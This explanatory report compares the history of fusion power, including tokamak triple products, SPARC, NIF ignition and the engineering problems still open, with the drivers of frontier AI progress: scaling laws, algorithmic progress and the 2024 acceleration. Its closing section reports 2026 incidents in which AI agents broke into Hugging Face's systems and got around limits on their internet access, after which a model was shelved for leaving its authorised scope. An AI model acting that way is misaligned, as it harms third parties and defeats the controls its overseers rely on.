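Fusion power has not yet had the kind of convincing demonstration that self-driving cars gave years before companies could sell many rides in them. Physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, but nobody has supplied a grid with electricity from it. Only one laboratory has released more fusion energy than it delivered to its target, and the first time it did so, its lasers used about a hundred times as much electrical energy as the fusion released.

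Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Most researchers use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which combine into a helium nucleus and a neutron. The neutron carries away four fifths of the energy. The helium nucleus has an electric charge, so magnets can hold it in the fuel, where it gives up the other fifth as heat. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse in useful numbers only at around 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their atoms. The best-studied machine, the tokamak, holds the plasma in a ring-shaped vessel with strong magnetic fields.

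### The triple product

Three quantities decide how much energy a plasma gives back: its density n (nuclei per cubic metre), its temperature T, and its energy confinement time τ_E, which measures how slowly heat leaks out. Physicists multiply them into one number, the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, derive the value a plasma needs by balancing its heating against its losses. For deuterium and tritium,

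n · T · τ_E = 3T² / [(1/5 + 1/Q) · ⟨σv⟩ · ε/4 − C√T]

Here Q, the energy gain, is the fusion power divided by the external heating power. ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily nuclei fuse at a given temperature, ε is the energy one reaction releases, and C√T accounts for heat that escapes as X-rays. The fraction 1/5 is the share of the reaction energy that the helium nuclei carry.

The requirement is lowest at a plasma temperature of about 14 keV, or 160 million degrees. A uniform plasma at that temperature needs a triple product of 4.6 × 10²⁰ for a gain of 1, and 2.9 × 10²¹ for ignition, when it stays hot with no outside heating. Real plasmas are cooler and thinner at the edge than at the centre, so a tokamak needs roughly 10²¹ at the centre for a gain of 1.

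A power station needs a gain far higher than 1. A station that turns 40 per cent of its heat into electricity, and whose heating systems deliver half the electricity they use to the plasma, would break even at a gain of 4. At a gain of 20, which is roughly what Wurzel and Hsu think a practical magnetic plant will need, it could sell about three quarters of its electricity.

The table uses measurements and projections from Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

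| Tokamak | Date | Density (10¹⁹ per m³) | Temperature (keV) | Confinement time (s) | Triple product (10²⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.25 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
| Alcator C, United States | 1984 | 150 | 1.5 | 0.052 | 1.2 |
| JET, Europe | 1991 | 4.1 | 18.6 | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| TFTR, United States | 1995 | 6.6 | 43 | 0.28 | 7.9 |
| JET | 1997 | 3.3 | 28 | 0.51 | 4.7 |
| JT-60U, Japan | 1998 | 4.8 | 16.8 | 0.69 | 5.6 |
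| JET | 2021 | 8.5 | 11 | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| SPARC, United States | 2027, planned | 40 | 20 | 0.77 | 62 |
| ITER, international | 2039, planned | 10 | 20 | 3.7 | 74 |

Between 1969 and 1995 the triple product rose about 40,000-fold. It doubled about every 20 months, slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip.

TFTR's record triple product makes it look closer to a gain of 1 than it was. At 43 keV, three times the ideal temperature, the formula requires a triple product of about 1.3 × 10²¹ for a gain of 1, even in a uniform plasma. TFTR's best gain was 0.27. JET reached 0.64 in 1997, the highest of any tokamak, with a lower triple product.

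### Why the record has stood since 1995

No tokamak has beaten TFTR's triple product, but hardly anyone has tried. The United States closed TFTR in 1997, and Japan retired JT-60U in 2008. JET ran on deuterium and tritium again in 2021 and 2023, but its operators wanted long pulses and practice for ITER more than records. Its best single pulses produced 59 and then 69 megajoules, at gains of 0.33 and 0.37. Newer tokamaks such as China's EAST and South Korea's KSTAR are smaller than JET and have reached only about an eightieth of TFTR's triple product.

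The next big step was ITER, a tokamak in southern France whose designers aim for 500 megawatts of fusion power and a gain of ten. American and Soviet leaders first backed the idea in 1985, and the project now expects to start using deuterium and tritium in 2039. In 1976, American planners projected a demonstration power plant by 1990 on the largest budget they considered and by 2005 on a moderate one, but spending soon fell below both.

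So progress stalled mostly because nobody built the next machines, but unsolved physics explains why the next one was so expensive. Heat leaks out of a tokamak mainly through turbulence, and nobody has found a way to suppress enough of it in a small plasma at ordinary field strengths. Physicists therefore planned a bigger plasma, which holds its heat longer. A better idea for controlling turbulence could have saved billions of dollars in construction.

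More money might not have fixed ITER's delays. *The SPARC Toroidal Field Model Coil Program* (Hartwig, Vieira and colleagues, 2023) links the size of machines like ITER to decades-long schedules, difficult assembly and complicated organisation.

They also describe a cheaper route that governments dropped. In the 1980s and 1990s, designers planned several compact tokamaks with very strong copper magnets, including the Compact Ignition Tokamak in the United States and Ignitor in Italy. Sponsors abandoned them because copper magnets were hard to scale up to a power plant and superconducting ones were becoming available. A copper machine might have shown decades ago whether a plasma that heats itself behaves as expected.

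### Why the magnetic field matters so much

Fusion power per cubic metre rises with the square of the density. Between about 10 and 20 keV it also rises roughly with the square of the temperature, so it rises with the square of the plasma's pressure. The pressure that a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of the field strength, B. Together these give

power density ∝ β² · B⁴

where β (beta) is the plasma's pressure as a fraction of the magnetic field's own pressure. Instabilities limit β to a few per cent in most tokamaks. If β stays the same, doubling the field gives 16 times the power from the same volume.

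ITER's field is about 5.3 tesla at the centre of the plasma, and SPARC's is 12.2. At equal β, SPARC would produce 28 times as much power per cubic metre. Its designers plan for a lower β than ITER's, with four times the density at the same temperature, which gives 16 times the power density at the centre. They can therefore aim for almost the same triple product in a much smaller machine. SPARC's plasma ring has a radius of 1.85 metres, according to *Feasibility of Negative Triangularity Equilibria in the SPARC Tokamak* (2026), compared with 6.2 metres for ITER.

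Until recently, no amount of money could buy a steady field that strong. Copper magnets reached about 8 tesla in the plasma, but only in pulses. The older superconductors, niobium compounds that carry current without resistance when very cold, allow about 5.5 tesla. Tokamaks that use them need radii of 6 to 9 metres to perform well enough.

### A superconductor from outside fusion

REBCO, a ceramic of rare-earth metals, barium, copper and oxygen, changed this. Scientists discovered it in 1987, so no amount of funding could have bought REBCO magnets in 1980. Within a few years of the discovery, theorists had worked out how magnets of nearly 20 tesla would improve a tokamak, but nobody could yet make the material in a usable form.

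Manufacturers spent decades learning to make high-temperature superconductors as thin coated tape, mostly for customers outside fusion. *Training and Upgrading Tokamak Power Plants with Remountable Superconducting Magnets* (2022) notes that the superconductors now going into fusion cables had been optimised for other applications. *Business models to assure availability of advanced superconductors for the accelerator sector* (2023) lists a 32-tesla laboratory magnet and a 28.2-tesla instrument for analysing molecules among the early high-field uses.

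MIT and Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which spun out of the university in 2018, then spent three years turning the tape into a fusion magnet. Their ten-tonne test coil used 270 kilometres of tape and reached 20.1 tesla at the conductor in 2021. The team also deliberately cut off the current to test whether the coil could survive a quench, a sudden loss of superconductivity, and the heat damaged part of it. Hartwig and colleagues say they had not optimised the coil for this test. Reaching 20.1 tesla took money, skilled engineers and three years, as expected in an input-limited field.

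Fusion companies then became large buyers of the tape themselves. *HTS Potential and Needs for Future Accelerator Magnets* (2025) attributes the growth in tape production over the previous fifteen years mainly to demand from compact fusion research, and links that growth to a large fall in cost. According to Volny's *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru*, CFS has ordered more than 10,000 kilometres of tape from the Japanese company Fujikura, about 37 times the length in the test coil.

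Large orders don't always make a material cheaper. ITER needed about 600 tonnes of niobium-tin wire, and world production rose from under 2 tonnes a year in the early 1990s to about 100, but the price per kilogram stayed close to its level in the late 1980s.

The tape might have arrived sooner if fusion sponsors had spent money on manufacturing in the 1990s. But few people working on fusion then could have known that this ceramic, among many candidate materials, would be worth developing.

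### SPARC at the end of 2026

CFS is assembling SPARC in Devens, Massachusetts. In 2021 the company hoped to reach a gain above 1 by 2025. In late July 2026 its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said the machine was about 80 per cent complete but gave no new completion date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. A month later, in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* on the company's blog, Shankland (2026) expected operations to start "in coming months". By late October the company was aiming to switch SPARC on in 2027, according to Cadena 3's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems recibe $85 millones para mejorar semiconductores de fusión*.

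SPARC will produce only a weak plasma when it is first switched on, and its operators will then raise the power in steps. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that the company predicts 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power and a gain above 10. Its physicists call a gain of 1 an easy target by comparison. They could try for it at full magnetic field with an ordinary plasma, or at a lower field with a plasma that holds heat better. The company has an obvious interest in sounding confident, but the table gives its confidence some support. SPARC's planned triple product is about six times the 10²¹ that a tokamak needs for a gain of 1, so the machine could still reach that gain with much worse confinement than planned, provided the plasma became hot enough.

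A gain of 10 would produce a plasma heated mainly by its own fusion reactions, which no tokamak has tested. In steady operation, helium nuclei from those reactions provide a share Q/(Q + 5) of the plasma's heating, where Q is the gain. That share was about 11 per cent at JET's best gain of 0.64, and would be 67 per cent at a gain of 10 and 80 per cent at 20. Operators control outside heating directly but can only influence self-heating. Fast helium nuclei may also excite waves that eject them from the plasma before they give up their heat. *Conceptual Study of a Collective Thomson Scattering Diagnostic for SPARC* (2024) describes SPARC's planned conditions as an "experimentally unexplored plasma regime". Physicists lack a facility for studying these effects, and SPARC could provide one within a year or two.

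A gain near 10 would be strong evidence that physicists in the 1990s understood tokamaks well enough but lacked the machine. If the magnets worked but the gain stayed far below 10, the most likely explanation would be a gap in physicists' understanding, and another large increase in funding for larger copies would look much less attractive.

### Ignition by laser

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, compresses its fuel with lasers instead of holding it with magnets. Its 192 beams enter a gold-coated cylinder a few millimetres across and fill it with X-rays, which crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium so quickly that the fuel burns before it can fly apart.

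The United States finished the laser at its National Ignition Facility in 2009 and planned to reach ignition by 2012. Researchers usually define ignition in laser fusion as releasing more fusion energy than the laser delivers to the target. Computer models had predicted success, but the early yields fell far short. The facility reached ignition in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. In April 2025 it released 8.6 megajoules using 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a 170 per cent higher yield with 1.5 per cent more laser energy.

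Better capsules explain part of that gain. The carbon shell contains a little tungsten, which shields the fuel from early heating. In the older design the tungsten sat in a layer with sharp edges, and simulations suggested that those edges made the implosion unstable and mixed shell material into the fuel. Researchers tried a version with tungsten that increases and decreases gradually through the shell. Two shots produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the nearest comparable shot with the old design, according to *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), and one of them matched the 8.6-megajoule record.

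This was an idea, and the capsule probably cost very little compared with the laser. But without a machine that cost billions, nobody could have tested the idea or learned from the earlier failures. In the thirteen years after the laser was ready, spending more on a bigger laser would have been one way forward, and better designs turned out to be another.

The laboratory can now use ignition as a tool. In a 2025 experiment, a team led from Los Alamos cut windows in the cylinder to let X-rays out and still produced 2.4 megajoules, according to Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026). The researchers want to use the X-rays to test how materials in nuclear weapons behave. Weapons research also helps explain why the government paid for NIF while many energy projects went unfunded.

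A power station of this kind is much further off. Wurzel and Hsu think it would need a gain of about 100, because lasers waste so much electricity. It would also fire 5 to 20 times a second, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*, whereas NIF achieved ignition ten times in the three years after its first success. At ten shots a second, a plant would use 864,000 targets a day. Inertia Enterprises (2026) has raised $450 million, licensed nearly 200 patents from Livermore, and is working with the laboratory on cheaper lasers and mass-produced targets. Most of that work looks like engineering that money can speed up, but the higher gain may need more ideas like the tungsten one.

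### What a tokamak power station still lacks

Even if SPARC gets a good result, the designers of a fusion power station would still have to prevent sudden losses of the plasma, find wall materials that survive years of neutron bombardment, and enable the plant to make its own tritium.

A tokamak plasma carries a large electric current, 8.7 million amperes in SPARC. Sometimes the plasma becomes unstable and collapses within thousandths of a second. This collapse, called a disruption, dumps heat on the walls and puts enormous forces on the vessel. Present machines survive many disruptions, but a power plant would store much more energy and could withstand very few. Operators can often avoid disruptions by staying away from the plasma's limits, and they can inject frozen gas to reduce the damage from a collapse. Nobody has shown that these methods are reliable enough for a plant, so the field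 probably still needs new ideas as well as a machine to test them on.

The stellarator, an existing alternative to the tokamak, holds its plasma with twisted magnets and needs no large plasma current, so it largely avoids disruptions. Its magnets are harder to build, and in Wurzel and Hsu's data, the best triple product from Germany's Wendelstein 7-X is about a thirteenth of TFTR's.

The wall problem comes from the neutrons that carry most of the fusion energy. They knock atoms out of place in the steel and create helium inside it, which can make it brittle. Researchers can expose samples in ordinary nuclear reactors, but most neutrons there have much less energy and produce less helium. A realistic test needs an intense source of fusion-energy neutrons and years of exposure. A sponsor can pay for the source and for testing many alloys in it at once. A stronger source would shorten the exposure,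 but it would still take time on any budget. If every known alloy failed, engineers would need a new material.

Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature. A plant producing 1,000 megawatts of fusion power all year would burn about 56 kilograms, probably more than the world's civilian stock. Engineers plan to surround the plasma with a blanket of lithium, which turns into tritium when it absorbs neutrons. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons will miss the lithium, so designers add beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when a fast one hits. Even a small shortfall in tritium would leave a plant without fuel. The nuclear reactions are well known, but nobody has run a complete blanket around a fusion plasma and recovered enough tritium from it. The main thing missing is a facility to do this.

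Some of these problems can become running costs. Hartwig and colleagues list magnets with joints that can be taken apart among the advantages of REBCO. If workers could open the magnets and replace a damaged vessel, a plant could operate with walls that lasted only a few years, though it would earn nothing during the repairs.

### Private money and the companies' dates

Fusion companies raised a record $4.5 billion over the past year, 69 per cent more than in the previous survey. *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026) reports these figures from a July survey by the Fusion Industry Association, the sector's trade group. The article gives a total of $14.2 billion and in one place says all of it was raised since 2021. The total is more likely an all-time figure, because the article also says it had grown by 650 per cent since 2021, which implies about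 $1.9 billion by then. CFS says its own $4 billion is about 30 per cent of everything the industry has ever raised, which is also consistent with an all-time total of $14.2 billion.

Much of this money followed results instead of causing them. CFS raised $1.8 billion after its magnet test in 2021, and Inertia raised its money after NIF's success. It is too early to judge how much the surge has improved energy gain, since no private company has reported a gain above 1.

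Investors are backing many designs at once, as the Manhattan Project did, but most of these designs have produced much weaker results than tokamaks. Wurzel and Hsu explain that the companies accept this because they expect simpler and cheaper plants. Zap Energy, which squeezes a thin column of plasma with an electric current, has published a triple product about 660 times smaller than TFTR's. General Fusion used explosives to compress a plasma in an earlier experiment. The density rose almost 200-fold, but the temperature barely changed because the plasma lost heat faster than the chamber could compress it. More tests might improve such designs a great deal, but the designs may also need an idea about confinement that nobody has yet.

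CFS says its first power station, ARC, will supply a grid in Virginia in the early 2030s. Some physicists doubt dates like this. Daniel Jassby, who spent decades at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, has argued since 2017 that tritium supply, neutron damage and the electricity a plant itself uses make fusion power much harder than its promoters suggest. A committee of the US National Academies was more hopeful in 2021, but it recommended aiming for a pilot plant that produces electricity between 2035 and 2040. If ARC opens on schedule, its owners will probably have to learn how the walls age by running the plant.

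## What spending has bought in frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable ones, can partly forecast what a bigger training run will achieve before they pay for it, whereas fusion companies have to build a machine to find out how well it works. The AI developers use scaling laws like the one Waymo's team found between training compute and prediction error. This predictability helped attract hundreds of billions of dollars, although the largest recent jump in test scores seems to have come from a change of method.

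### What a scaling law predicts

Developers first train a language model by showing it an enormous amount of text and adjusting it to predict each next piece, a stage called pre-training. A number called the loss measures how poor its predictions are. As developers use more training compute C, the loss L usually falls in the same way as Waymo's prediction error:

L = L∞ + a · C^(−b)

L∞ is again the loss that no amount of compute removes. The rest of the loss is avoidable, and b determines how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured b of 0.093 for a modern design, so each doubling of compute multiplies the avoidable loss by 2^(−0.093), or about 0.94.

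| Training compute | Avoidable loss left | Reduction from the last doubling | Extra compute for that doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | |
| 2 | 93.8 | 6.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 87.9 | 5.9 | 2 |
| 8 | 82.4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 16 | 77.3 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 32 | 72.4 | 4.8 | 16 |

The fifth doubling of compute adds 16 times as much compute as the first but reduces the avoidable loss by less, so each added unit reduces it only about 1/21 as much. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute. An earlier study that used different text found that loss fell faster with compute, with an exponent b of 0.154. At that value, halving the avoidable loss would take 90 times as much compute.

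Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI popularised these scaling laws in 2020 and advised developers to enlarge the model faster than the amount of text it learns from. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models in the 2020 experiments. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, if developers had been following the earlier advice, the correction was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute at the training budgets of 2023.

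Both laws describe only pre-training. Since 2024, companies have also spent heavily on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, and on letting models work longer on each answer. In a November 2025 interview with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he knew of no relation for these newer methods as clean as the one for pre-training.

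In the same interview, Sutskever explained why companies loved the pre-training recipe. Adding compute and data was "a very low-risk way of investing your resources", whereas a company that pays researchers to come up with something new may get nothing. A scaling law removes only part of the risk, though, because a company can't infer from the forecast loss which jobs its model will be able to do or what customers will pay.

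### How fast the inputs have grown

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, quote an older study which found that training compute doubled every 18 months before 2010 (about 1.6-fold a year) and every six months from 2010 to 2022 (4-fold a year). For the largest models since late 2015, the same study found a doubling every ten months (about 2.3-fold a year).

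Capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon is also rising, from about $410 billion in 2025 to about $725 billion planned for 2026, an increase of 77 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). These figures overstate how much research funding has grown, because much of the equipment serves customers.

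As their methods improve, developers also need less compute to get the same result. This is called algorithmic progress. If better methods let a company match an old model with a third of the compute, its "effective compute" is three times its actual compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given performance 2.8-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, or 22,000-fold in all. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives 3.5-fold a year for all models with a compute estimate (margin of error 2.6 to 4.8) and 2.7-fold for frontier models (1.1 to 6.5). Published estimates collected in an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter suggest a gain of several-fold a year, but their margins of error together range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The essay's author guesses 10-fold, with a range from 2 to 50, when training after pre-training is included.

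One comparison in the essay avoids some of the statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does much better on a standard test of general knowledge. The essay uses this comparison to estimate a gain of two- to five-fold a year.

### Compute and better methods

The simplest way to divide past gains between compute and better methods is to compare their growth rates. Over about ten years, training compute grew by roughly seven orders of magnitude, and Ho and colleagues' measure of algorithmic progress grew by a little over four. On a logarithmic scale, compute would then account for about 60 per cent of the growth in effective compute, and better methods for about 40 per cent.

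This division is uncertain because most estimates of algorithmic progress are confounded with compute. Analysts usually infer progress from the models companies have trained, and companies decide how much compute to use partly according to how good their methods are. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows how this can bias the estimates. They overstate the contribution of compute if the laboratories with the best methods also train the biggest models, and understate it if good methods let a laboratory succeed with a smaller model.

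Whitfill isn't sure which of these happens more. In his simulation, methods actually improved by 45 per cent a year, but the estimate was 16.5 per cent in one case and 93 per cent in the other. He also found that the exponent linking loss to the amount of text was about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' results and about 0.37 in controlled experiments. As a first pass, this suggests that they overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, which would reduce growth of 2.8 times a year to growth of roughly 12 per cent a year. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data.

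A second problem is that some methods help more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models using the LSTM, an older design, and the transformer, which replaced it after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that the LSTM would need 352 times as much, even with the transformer's compute divided the way Kaplan and colleagues had advised.

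Researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it came from the transformer and the corrected scaling rule. All the smaller improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain combined.

A company can keep using one old idea, spend more on compute every year, and appear to make rapid algorithmic progress. The measured rate also depends on which models are compared. Gundlach and colleagues consider transformers that switch on only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs increases by about 63 per cent a year as they grow, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold.

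These results come from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate them across four or five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also put less work into tuning LSTMs than transformers. The Epoch AI essay points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, so scale can't explain everything. Its author thinks better data explains more of that improvement, so the term "algorithmic progress" may be misleading.

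Three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress all imply a three- to four-fold gain a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they measure different things, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Two concern the cost of training a model. The third concerns the cost of running one, which falls mostly when a small model learns from a larger one's answers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, adds that methods may improve faster at reproducing old abilities cheaply than at creating new ones. If so, a funding surge aimed at new abilities would get less from algorithmic progress than the usual figures suggest.

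If Gundlach and colleagues are right, compute and ideas are hard to separate. Sutskever says the researchers who invented the transformer used no more than 64 processors in any one experiment, which he estimates is equal to about two of today's. The idea was therefore cheap to develop, but its full value appeared only when companies spent far more on it. Another such idea might look useless in a small test.

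### The 2024 acceleration

To see whether the funding surge sped up progress, researchers need a measure that covers many years. Individual tests stop being useful too early because models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI combines almost 40 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 on it in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, an acceleration of about 90 per cent, according to Epoch AI. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Epoch AI found that growth in this measure sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024.

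The higher rate has held since. Epoch AI fitted a line to record-setting models that can reason at length and found that scores rose 14 points a year from September 2024. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, when the line was at 162.0. Epoch AI later scored GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167, compared with about 165 on the line.

Rising spending can still be contributing to progress even if the rate of progress stays the same. If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, gaining a constant number of points each year requires effective compute to grow by a constant factor each year. Chip makers similarly had to keep hiring researchers to maintain Moore's law.

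A sudden acceleration is harder to explain by spending. Suppose that each year compute grew 4.1-fold and methods improved 3-fold, so that effective compute grew about 12-fold and the index rose 8 points. For the index to rise 15 points a year, effective compute would have to grow about 110-fold. Training compute has grown far more slowly than that.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning, the new kind of training, explains the timing better. The model writes out long workings, a program checks the final answer, and the training strengthens the steps that led to a correct one. OpenAI released the first well-known models of this kind, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models started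 higher and improved two to three times as fast.

DeepSeek's models show the effect on a small scale. The company's V3 model scored 133.1 in December 2024. R1, a reasoning model it built from V3, scored 139.7 less than a month later, a gain of 6.6 points. Non-reasoning models at the frontier took about a year to improve that much.

Reinforcement learning doesn't fully explain the acceleration either. Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Companies also began using more compute to answer questions at about the same time as they began the new training, so the index can't separate their effects.

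The third explanation is that the tests changed, or that developers began training for them. *General capability*, a forum post, points out that the size of a point on the index depends on modelling assumptions, so 15 points now may not be the same progress as 15 points earlier. Sutskever suspects that companies design reinforcement-learning exercises with published tests in mind. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the slow early trend partly depends on them.

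Epoch AI's fourth measure gives this explanation some support. It uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems for which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on WeirdML didn't accelerate, while the three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, which is too little for a reliable test.

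The new method probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and the choice of tests probably made the acceleration look more general than it was. Money paid for the experiments and for the rapid growth of reinforcement learning afterwards. This resembles computer Go, where a new way to evaluate positions made extra computing much more useful.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Two OpenAI models from 2025 allow a rough test of how much training compute matters. GPT-4.5, released in February, was then the company's largest pre-trained model. GPT-5, released in August, probably took less compute to train. According to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months got its gains from reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training.

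| Model | Release | Score on the index | Gain over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 21.2 |

GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, a gap equal to nearly a year of progress even at the faster rate. If total training compute had determined the scores, GPT-4.5 would have scored higher. This is good evidence that bigger training runs alone did not cause the acceleration. But OpenAI has not confirmed SemiAnalysis's account, and GPT-5 had five more months of improvements of all kinds.

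GPT-4.5 scored two points above the trend for models without reasoning training, so that result doesn't show that larger pre-training had stopped working. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pre-training and can now combine larger pre-training with reasoning training.

Money also mattered for GPT-5. Reinforcement learning needs a great deal of compute because a model must write thousands of steps to produce one graded answer. Sutskever had heard from people on Twitter that companies were already using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

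A later report suggests a further acceleration. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but acknowledged that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. The index showed no such change up to September.

### Whether more inputs will be enough

People who expect more inputs to be enough for continued progress in AI point to its past progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes that progress to large increases in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. It argues that all three could plausibly keep growing at close to their historical rates for another five years, and that AI abilities would keep improving as they grew. Like Sutton's essay on search and learning, it draws on decades in which methods that used more computing outperformed others.

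The steady rise of the index since 2024 supports this forecast, as do the open Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra solved and the many more that a newer model solved soon afterwards. But Google DeepMind counts better algorithms as an input, while this report uses the word only for things money can buy more of. If paying more researchers brings improvements at a regular rate, the difference hardly matters. But if progress depends on a few discoveries like the transformer, a forecast based on the average rate of progress could be wrong for years at a time.

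Sutskever thinks the field has returned to an age of research. He dates the previous one to roughly 2012 to 2020, and the age of scaling that followed to roughly 2020 to 2025. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. In his view, scaling led every company to do the same thing, so there are now more companies than ideas.

Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise far worse than people. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and probably has the better career. The first student's practice doesn't carry over to other work, and Sutskever thinks the same problem in models helps explain why they pass hard tests but can reintroduce a bug they have just fixed.

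In a clarification reported by The Decoder (2025), he said that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. The nine points that the best score gained between November 2025 and June 2026 therefore don't refute him. Better evidence against him would be a model that learned a new kind of work from a few examples, or progress in fields without automatic checking that was as fast as in mathematics. The flat rate on WeirdML is weak evidence for his view. His company had raised $3 billion to try a different approach, so he has a commercial interest in this view, just as the larger laboratories have one in the value of scale.

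Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that a machine needs to learn how the physical world works, which text describes poorly. One of his examples is that a teenager learns to drive with about ten hours of practice, while Waymo's team used 447,000 hours of driving to train the prediction models in its scaling study.

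Sutskever suggests that evolution partly explains this example. It may have given people excellent vision and movement, so a teenager doesn't start from nothing. But he thinks evolution can't explain why people also need much less practice than models to learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for it to have prepared anyone.

The 2026 results in mathematics count against any claim that language models can only repeat what people have written. They don't settle LeCun's claim, which covers the full range of human abilities, including physical ones. Developers have also started training their models on images and video, so a future success might not clearly count for or against language models.

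### Data as an input

More compute is useful in pre-training only if developers also have more text. Compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text. If model size and text grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, each grows with the square root of compute. At that rate, if compute grows 4.1-fold a year, developers need about twice as much text every year, or about 35 times as much after five years. People don't write that fast, and Sutskever says that the data is finite.

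Companies can buy some substitutes by paying experts to write problems and solutions, and engineers to build practice environments for reinforcement learning. According to the Epoch AI essay, Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Models can also generate training text for other models. In one early case, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the larger model it was trained to imitate, while using 3 per cent of the training compute. But this method copied existing abilities. To get new ones, a company needs another source of information, such as a program that checks answers.

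Data may run short for work without such a check. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that developers would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Its author expects shortages like this to slow AI progress without preventing it from accelerating. This forecast depends partly on whether future models learn from fewer examples, the ability Sutskever thinks is missing.

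### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI companies stopped some work that they had the money, chips and methods to continue. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported a wider pause covering the company's most capable models whenever they used tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its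 authorised scope.

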